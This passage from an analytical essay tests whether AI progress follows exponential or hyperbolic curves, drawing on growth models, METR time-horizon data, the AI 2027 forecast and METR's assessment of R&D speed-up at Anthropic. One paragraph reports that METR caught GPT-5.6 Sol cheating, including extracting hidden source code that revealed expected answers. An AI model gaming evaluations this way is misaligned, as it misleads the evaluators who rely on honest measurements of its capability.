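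That isn't circular if the observations come from somewhere other than the series the model has to explain. Birth counts are separate from estimates of world output, and they show fertility falling as incomes rose, first in the developed countries and since the 1950s in most of the world. The link failed in many countries at different dates, so the evidence for its failure is much better than the evidence for a break that someone places on a single curve to improve the fit. Some of this evidence was available in 1960, when von Foerster and his colleagues extended their hyperbola. Fertility in developed countries had by then been falling, with interruptions, for about 80 years.

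The evidence that smaller families stopped *economic* growth from accelerating is weaker. The timing fits for the richest countries, where the growth rate of income per person stopped rising around 1900, about when the children not born in the 1880s because families were smaller would have started work. Suppose that, if fertility had nothing to do with it, the acceleration was equally likely to end in any of the ten half-centuries between 1500 and 2000. The timing then favours a connection by at most 10 to 1. But in the same half-century companies began to organise research in laboratories and factories adopted electricity, so the timing is equally good evidence for any explanation based on those changes.

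World output fits less well, because in the 1950s it was still growing faster than Roodman's hyperbola implies, and it fell behind only later. Davidson responds by looking at income per person in the leading economies instead. The two series differ for good reasons. In poorer countries, death rates fell before birth rates, so populations grew faster for decades, and these countries could adopt existing technology. Still, an explanation that allows the break to appear around 1900 in one series and after 1960 in another is harder to refute.

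The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, which would provide a fairer test. If Davidson is right, the number of researchers will then grow more slowly, and so will income per person, unless machines take over the research. He made this forecast in 2021, before anyone could know the result. He thinks there is a roughly 75% chance that the modern era is explained by semi-endogenous growth, in which the growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows.

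### The puzzle of steady growth per person

The American record fits that explanation poorly. Output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth has fallen by three-quarters.

Jones attributes much of the growth to temporary sources. Workers spent longer in school, and a rising share of them did research. Neither trend can continue forever, because people can't spend their whole lives in school and no more than 100% of workers can be researchers. On this view, population alone could sustain only a growth rate well below what Americans are used to, and growth per person will eventually slow.

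A temporary source can still sustain steady growth for a long time. Suppose that technology has to improve by 1% a year, that λ is 1, and that β is 3.1, which is the estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of researchers then has to grow by 3.1% a year. If population grows by 0.7% a year, as it did in the United States in the 2010s, the share of people who do research must rise by 2.4% a year, doubling every 29 years. Starting from 1% of the population, it would take about 190 years for everybody to become a researcher, after which the share could rise no further.

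By the same calculation, population growth of 2.9% a year would have supplied nearly all the extra researchers in the 1820s, and their share would have had to rise by only 0.2% a year. By the 2010s, it had to rise twelve times as fast. (Researchers in other countries complicate the calculation, since Americans use their ideas too.) Jones's account doesn't explain what would have sped up the move into research just as population growth slowed, which is why Roodman doubts that steady growth has a natural theory.

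Davidson discusses one attempt to supply such a theory, a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto. In this model, returns to research are increasing, which would normally make growth accelerate. But higher returns attract new firms, and each new firm spreads the research more thinly. Markets create firms at exactly the rate that keeps growth exponential, without any finely tuned parameter. Davidson finds two of the model's implications hard to believe. The first is that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated. The second is that a law against new firms would send output to infinity in a finite time.

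The model raised his expectation of exponential growth only slightly. His search for theories left him more inclined to think that the steady growth of the last century or so is a passing phase, perhaps between past acceleration and future slowdown. A causal prior based on this research should therefore give less weight to continued growth at 2% than the smoothness of the American record suggests.

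### Machines in place of births

If the loop stopped because output no longer produced labour, anything that lets output produce labour again could restart it. Davidson imagines robots that can do every job more cheaply than a person. Total labour would then include robot labour, and people could invest output in building more robots. In that case, he expects growth to accelerate again, as it did before 1880. His forecast depends on the causal link rather than on extending the GWP curve, so the slowdown since the 1960s is not direct evidence against it.

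A loop could also form without new robots or factories. If AI systems do the research that improves AI software, each improvement lets the same computers run more of these systems. Ord writes the amount of research labour as

L = C · A

where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the efficiency of the software. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

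If C stays constant, this is the growth equation used throughout, with scale exponent B = λ − β, so it produces a singularity if λ > β. Ord notes that the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also make their successors more intelligent.

The link from software to labour is more reliable than the link from food to births, which depends on how many children people want. Once AI systems can do all the research, software that halves the computing power each one needs lets twice as many run on the same machines.

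But each improvement adds less labour than it did in Kremer's model. With a land share of one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supported 3% more people, so with λ = 1 the loop could accelerate for any β below 3. In Ord's equation a 1% improvement adds only 1% more labour, so β has to be below 1. If β for AI software were as high as the 3.1 or 4.0 estimated for the American economy, software alone could not produce a singularity. For it to do so, progress in AI software would have to get harder much more slowly than progress in most research fields.

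### Estimates of the exponent

Some evidence suggests that it is such a field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill), which are based on the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so B is 0.39.

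Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 31%. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling every 4.5 months, the recent pace, and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. On the same assumptions, efficiency would become infinite two months later.

The 90% intervals for the ratio are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The λ of 1.40 is also above the upper limit of 1 that Ord gives to allow for duplicated work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 would make B slightly negative.

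That correction isn't quite right, because when research effort and software both improve at steady rates, we can estimate the ratio λ/β from the data much better than λ or β alone. If the ratio stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, β falls to 0.72 and B is 0.28. For the next table, we assume that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The highest and lowest ratios in the table are the ends of the first interval.

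| λ/β | B | Length of the fifth doubling | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 0.52 | 1.1 months | 15 months |
| 1.39 | 0.28 | 2.1 months | 26 months |
| 1.00 | 0 | 4.5 months | never |
| 0.73 | −0.38 | 13 months | never |

A single interval from one area of research thus ranges from a singularity in little over a year to progress that fades. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which links this work to the 1960 hyperbola, uses the values 1.40 and 1.01 "for illustration only", which seems to be as much trust as they deserve.

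Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the true ratio may differ. The estimates measure the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Computing power also grew very quickly during the period the data cover, and some software improvements work well only on very large computers. Some gains attributed to software may therefore have needed more hardware, and the ratio would be lower if hardware stopped growing. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise the ratio.

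Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress without further growth in outside inputs, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows, how much AI capabilities improve when software does, and how much research effort rises when capabilities do. The loop is strong enough if the product is above 1.

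The estimate for the first quantity is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The estimate for the second is 6.5, with capabilities measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, which they think is probably too high. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and at that rate the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit of each point was probably rising, so the latest points may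 be worth more.

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation, so this result doesn't contradict them. But the value of 1 for the returns to research matters for their question. If research effort grew only as fast as software efficiency, a value of 1 would give exponential growth, exactly on the boundary. If computing power stayed fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would probably less than double research effort, because they would have to share the same machines for experiments, and progress would then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, but it shows how easily a different measure of research effort can remove the singularity.

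### Bottlenecks

Whether the shortage of computing power matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a software loop could accelerate on a fixed stock of computers. But a lack of computing power may hold researchers back if they have to run experiments at the scale of the largest current systems. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe these findings as inconclusive.

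Tasks that AI can't speed up would also weaken the loop. Suppose that running an AI system involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing power it uses to zero, the system still needs half as much as before, so overall efficiency can only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits of this kind to produce temporary spurts of growth. A forecaster would find it hard to distinguish a spurt from the start of a hyperbola, because growth in a spurt also accelerates until the unimproved process uses most of the computing power.

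Adding a million researchers also helps little if each discovery has to wait for the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard equation for assuming that every doubling of the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. If discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, λ in Ord's equation would fall as L grew, and B could go from positive to negative. The article still concludes that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but it considers the usual extrapolation implausible.

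The minimum length of a feedback loop sets another limit. Under Chan and colleagues' estimates, the ninth doubling of software efficiency would take about 16 days, but a long training run can take three months or more. Developers could improve an existing model without retraining it, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but nobody has good data on how far either method can go. Training data could also run short, though Chan and colleagues think this matters less for AI research, where a system can quickly test its own changes, than for fields such as biology, where experiments are slow and expensive.

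### Wider loops

The strictest version of the argument keeps computing power constant. If better AI also produces better chips or pays for more of them, C grows along with A and the loop is stronger. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop alone about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, a loop through better chip technology about 65%, and a loop through producing more chips about 80%. The wider loops are more likely to work, but they have longer minimum times because companies have to build factories and power supplies.

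*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research in several fields with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances quickly enough, but it's hard to check in advance whether it will.

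In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek find that the effect of automation on growth depends heavily on which work machines take over. Fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not be enough to cause it. This is consistent with the history of the population loop. Before the demographic transition, output supported both the workers who grew the food and the people who had the ideas, whereas the software loop replaces only the people who have the ideas.

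These estimates and forecasts are not fully independent. Chan and colleagues take their λ and β from Ho and Whitfill, and Whitfill also worked on both of the studies of bottlenecks and returns to research described above. Davidson wrote the Open Philanthropy report and co-authored both the simulation and the paper by Chan and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and call for experiments. An AI company could, for instance, give some research teams more computing power and others more AI labour, then compare their progress. This would provide evidence, independent of the growth curve, about λ and the need for computing power.

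## Computing and AI performance trends

Because of Moore's law, people usually describe progress in computing as exponential. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether progress is exponential using six series that measure how well machines store, send and process information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century.

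They fitted the same growth equation as before, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), to record-breaking machines only, and allowed for errors that come in runs. B was significantly above zero in all six series, so they rejected exponential growth. The estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be meaningful.

A pair of exponentials with a break between them and a doubly exponential curve each fitted about as well as the hyperbola. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pair scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, but by too little to choose between them. Nagy and colleagues still distrusted the pair for forecasting, since someone who allows one break has no reason to rule out another.

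Nagy and colleagues also proposed a cause. In their model, an innovation needs many components and arrives when the last one is ready, and F(t) is the probability that it has arrived by time t. If there are many independent components, F usually takes one of only three standard forms. They assume that the technology's cost is −ln F(t) and its performance is 1 divided by the cost, so the three forms give hyperbolic growth, exponential growth and growth slower than exponential.

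Growth is hyperbolic if there is a latest possible date for the last component. F reaches 1 on that date, so cost falls to zero and performance becomes infinite. If instead each missing component has the same chance of arriving every year, growth is exponential. Nagy and colleagues used the fitted curves to decide which case applied, so their mechanism can't serve as a causal prior for the same six series.

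### METR's time horizons

The most debated series for AI is much shorter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI systems the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In the table that METR (2026) published in January, the horizon rises from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

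The horizon doubles about every 196 days if the fit starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. These doubling times correspond to growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year.

A hyperbola would produce shrinking doubling times like these, but so would a single lasting jump to a faster exponential. After such a jump, a fit that starts in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones, and a later start leaves out more of the slow years. The next table shows exponential fits to two invented histories, each with evenly spaced readings from the start of 2019 to the end of 2025.

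| Fit starts in | METR's doubling time | Hyperbola | One jump in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 111 days | 108 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 89 days | 89 days |

The hyperbola has a B of 0.22 and becomes infinite in September 2026. In the other history, the horizon doubles every 279 days until the start of 2024 and every 89 days after that. Each has two adjustable numbers, chosen to match the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests them. Both miss it by about 20 days, and they differ by only three days.

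A change in the tasks can also look like acceleration. METR's January table used a larger set of tasks, and this alone cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks probably follows a slightly different distribution.

GPT-5's horizon therefore became 2.4 to 3.6 times as long relative to those of the two GPT-4 versions, although the systems were the same. To make a steady doubling time of 196 days look like 89 days over two years, however, the tasks would have to exaggerate growth about 22-fold. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the acceleration but not all of it. (In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That would lengthen the 89 days by only a few days.)

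Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves predict the performance of later models from that of earlier ones. Across METR's horizons and two other measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to other models. On the logarithmic scale, the trend for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. A fourth measure, in which models get five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

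One of the eight curves is called hyperbolic, but for METR's data it fits a hyperbola to the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI did not test a hyperbola in the time horizon itself, which is a much less explosive curve.

The pair of trends has a causal basis. Around 2024, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and to use more computing power on each answer. We can observe this change without looking at the horizons, so we should penalize the pair's extra parameters less than if we had placed the break wherever it fit best. But the change doesn't show how long the faster rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power.

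*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) argues that even exponential growth lacks support. It fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data and finds that the steepest part has already passed. If the curve describes the horizon in hours, later gains should shrink. So far they haven't, as the horizon rose from 5.3 hours in November 2025 to at least 16 hours by spring 2026.

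### The top of the scale

The second of those figures is for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A horizon that doubled every 89 days from Claude Opus 4.5 onward would have reached 16 hours by mid-April 2026. METR's measurements therefore became unreliable just as the hyperbola and the faster exponential were about to diverge.

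In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models' performance lags on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the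 designs useful. The new tasks extend the range of task lengths, but they also change the mix of tasks again, so a bend in the trend where the old and new tasks meet could come from the tasks rather than the models.

### A hyperbola fitted in August 2025

Soon after METR measured GPT-5, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong fitted its horizons with

H = C / (t_S − t)^q

where H is the horizon, C is a constant and t_S is the date of the singularity. This is a hyperbola with B = 1/q. The contributor had expected it because some physical quantities diverge in this way near a phase change. With q = 1, the average squared error was about a third of the exponential's, and higher values of q did better still. For q between 1 and 3, the singularity fell between November 2025 and November 2026.

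A reader checked the code and found a mistake. The contributor had fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in hours, but the exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of hours. Comparing the two fits by their errors in hours then put the exponential at a disadvantage.

The choice of scale greatly affects how much each error counts. Suppose a curve misses a 200-minute horizon by 10% and puts a one-minute horizon at two minutes. The first miss counts 400 times as much as the second if we square the errors in minutes, but the second counts about 53 times as much as the first if we square the errors in logarithms.

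When the reader fitted both curves in hours, the total squared error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fitted better in logarithms. The contributor accepted the correction and added a notice to the post saying that the motivation for a hyperbola still held but had no experimental support so far. The reader didn't think the exponential was proven either, because a doubly exponential curve and an S-shaped one also fitted well and gave very different forecasts.

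Another warning sign in the original fits was that the hyperbola's errors kept shrinking until q reached 40, where B is only 0.025 and the curve is nearly exponential. The contributor excluded values of q above 3, partly because such exponents are usually around 1 in physics. That restriction was a prior, and it largely determined the early singularity dates. An analogy with phase changes is a poor basis for that prior because it doesn't describe anything that makes AI systems better.

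METR's later measurements provide a fairer test. The next table extends the reader's exponential and the contributor's hyperbolas (q = 2 and q = 3) from August 2025.

| Curve | Late November 2025 | Late March 2026 | Infinite on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.9 hours | 7.4 hours | never |
| Hyperbola, B = 0.5 | 6.4 hours | 131 hours | 6 May 2026 |
| Hyperbola, B = 0.33 | 5.0 hours | 19 hours | 15 November 2026 |
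| METR's measurement | 4.8 hours | at least 16 hours | – |

The exponential with a doubling time of 137 days was too slow. The hyperbola with B = 0.33 was close in November and consistent with the measurement in March, although the original argument for it rested on a mistake. But its singularity was due two days after von Foerster's doomsday, and AI systems were still failing at tasks that people can do. An exponential that started from 4.8 hours in November and doubled every 89 days would have reached about 13 hours by late March, which is also fairly close to the measurement. The hyperbola's early success is therefore weak evidence for a singularity.

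### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. One of the models behind it extends METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time, until AI can do the coding for AI research much faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasters each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

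The curve starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

This is a hyperbola with a B of about 0.15. The causal argument for it is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project may have little left to learn for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may take more new skills. The forecasters suggested that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each of those steps is five or six doublings, and 0.9 multiplied by itself that many times is a little over a half, so a 10% reduction per doubling matches their guess.

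A computational physicist who examined the model's code doubted the guess. The physicist argued that an amateur with good tutorials can finish many week-long jobs, but a year-long job often needs someone with years of experience. AI systems also learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects. Neither side had measured how much extra skill longer tasks require.

The physicist's stronger criticism concerned the curve, which reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon because the model takes the first doubling time as an input. When another critic changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026. The original version also kept the 10% fixed in every simulation, although few other assumptions affected the result as much. The forecasters later let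 it vary.

The forecasters had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that correcting for this would make growth look more superexponential. The physicist pointed out that the correction would do the opposite. If the delay shrinks from seven months to one, models come out closer together than they were trained, so growth measured by release date looks faster than it was. One of the forecasters agreed to drop the argument.

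The model includes a second cause of acceleration, which is that AI speeds up research and shortens the doubling times further. The forecasters had also cited METR's finding that the horizon grew faster in 2024 and 2025 as support for the superexponential curve. A critic in a LessWrong discussion called this double counting, because if AI was already speeding up research, as the model assumed, that could explain the faster growth by itself.

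A forecaster correctly replied that the two causes are different and can operate together, but their combined effect must equal the observed speed-up. If growth became twice as fast while AI made research 1.5 times as fast, longer tasks getting easier can explain only the remaining factor of 1.33. Attributing the whole doubling to easier tasks and then multiplying by the research effect would predict that growth became three times as fast, when it had only doubled.

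### What an infinite horizon would mean

Another argument for a finite-time singularity is that an AI system better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon, meaning that it would succeed at tasks of any length with the stated reliability, like Ord's machine that stops failing. Unlike an infinite population, an infinite time horizon isn't physically impossible.

Longer tasks still leave more time for things to go wrong. If a system makes a fatal mistake in 1% of working hours, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. Reducing the rate to 0.1% raises the horizon to 693 hours. If the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially. It becomes infinite only if fatal mistakes stop completely. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that a system that completes 99% of million-year tasks would complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time.

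An AI system's time horizon can become infinite more easily if it is measured against human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task at which a system is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

People also fail more often at long tasks, so a system can overtake them at every length without being perfect at any. Suppose its log-odds of success (the logarithm of its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are 1 unit higher than a person's for a one-minute task. If this advantage shrinks by 0.1 units with each doubling of task length, the two are equal after ten doublings, at about 17 hours. If it shrinks by 0.05 units, they are equal after twenty doublings, at about two years. If it doesn't shrink, the horizon is infinite.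 Steady progress in reliability can therefore produce a singularity in this measure without any feedback from AI to research.

In the comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a critic expected the horizon to grow exponentially until the last few doublings. The defender of the human-relative measure answered that theory and a statistical comparison favoured hyperbolic growth, but accepted that METR's own horizons probably grew exponentially. The same AI systems can thus show exponential growth on one measure and hyperbolic growth on another.

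### Measuring the feedback directly

Evidence from inside AI companies can test the feedback loop without relying on the shape of a curve. Cunningham and colleagues, whose September 2026 estimate appears above, judged that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but was probably getting stronger. METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where it saw internal data on unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews.

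METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

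METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

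Staff surveys give much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers such answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

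Even if the employees were right, the company's progress could be much slower. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long. Even if that 55% took no time, the whole job would be only 2.2 times as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to code, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. If coding and other work each take half the time, and both are needed in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding can at most double the output.

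METR's result doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues. They asked whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs such as computing power stopped growing. METR found that growth in training compute hadn't sped up, not that it had stopped. AI can double the pace of research in a company that is still adding computers, yet be unable to sustain the acceleration once the company stops adding them.

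A doubled pace is not enough to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. If the pace doubled once and stays there, growth is exponential again at a higher rate, whereas hyperbolic growth requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is only slight evidence of continuing acceleration because the change is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

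METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, and defends the removals as a way to avoid helping others go faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in August Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while one indicator in its private report implied 1.97.

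Data from OpenAI suggest a slower trend in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicts. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. The data cover only four months at one company, but they concern the kind of work on which the feedback loop depends. If AI improves much faster at tests than at research, a hyperbola fitted to test results will exaggerate the strength of that loop.
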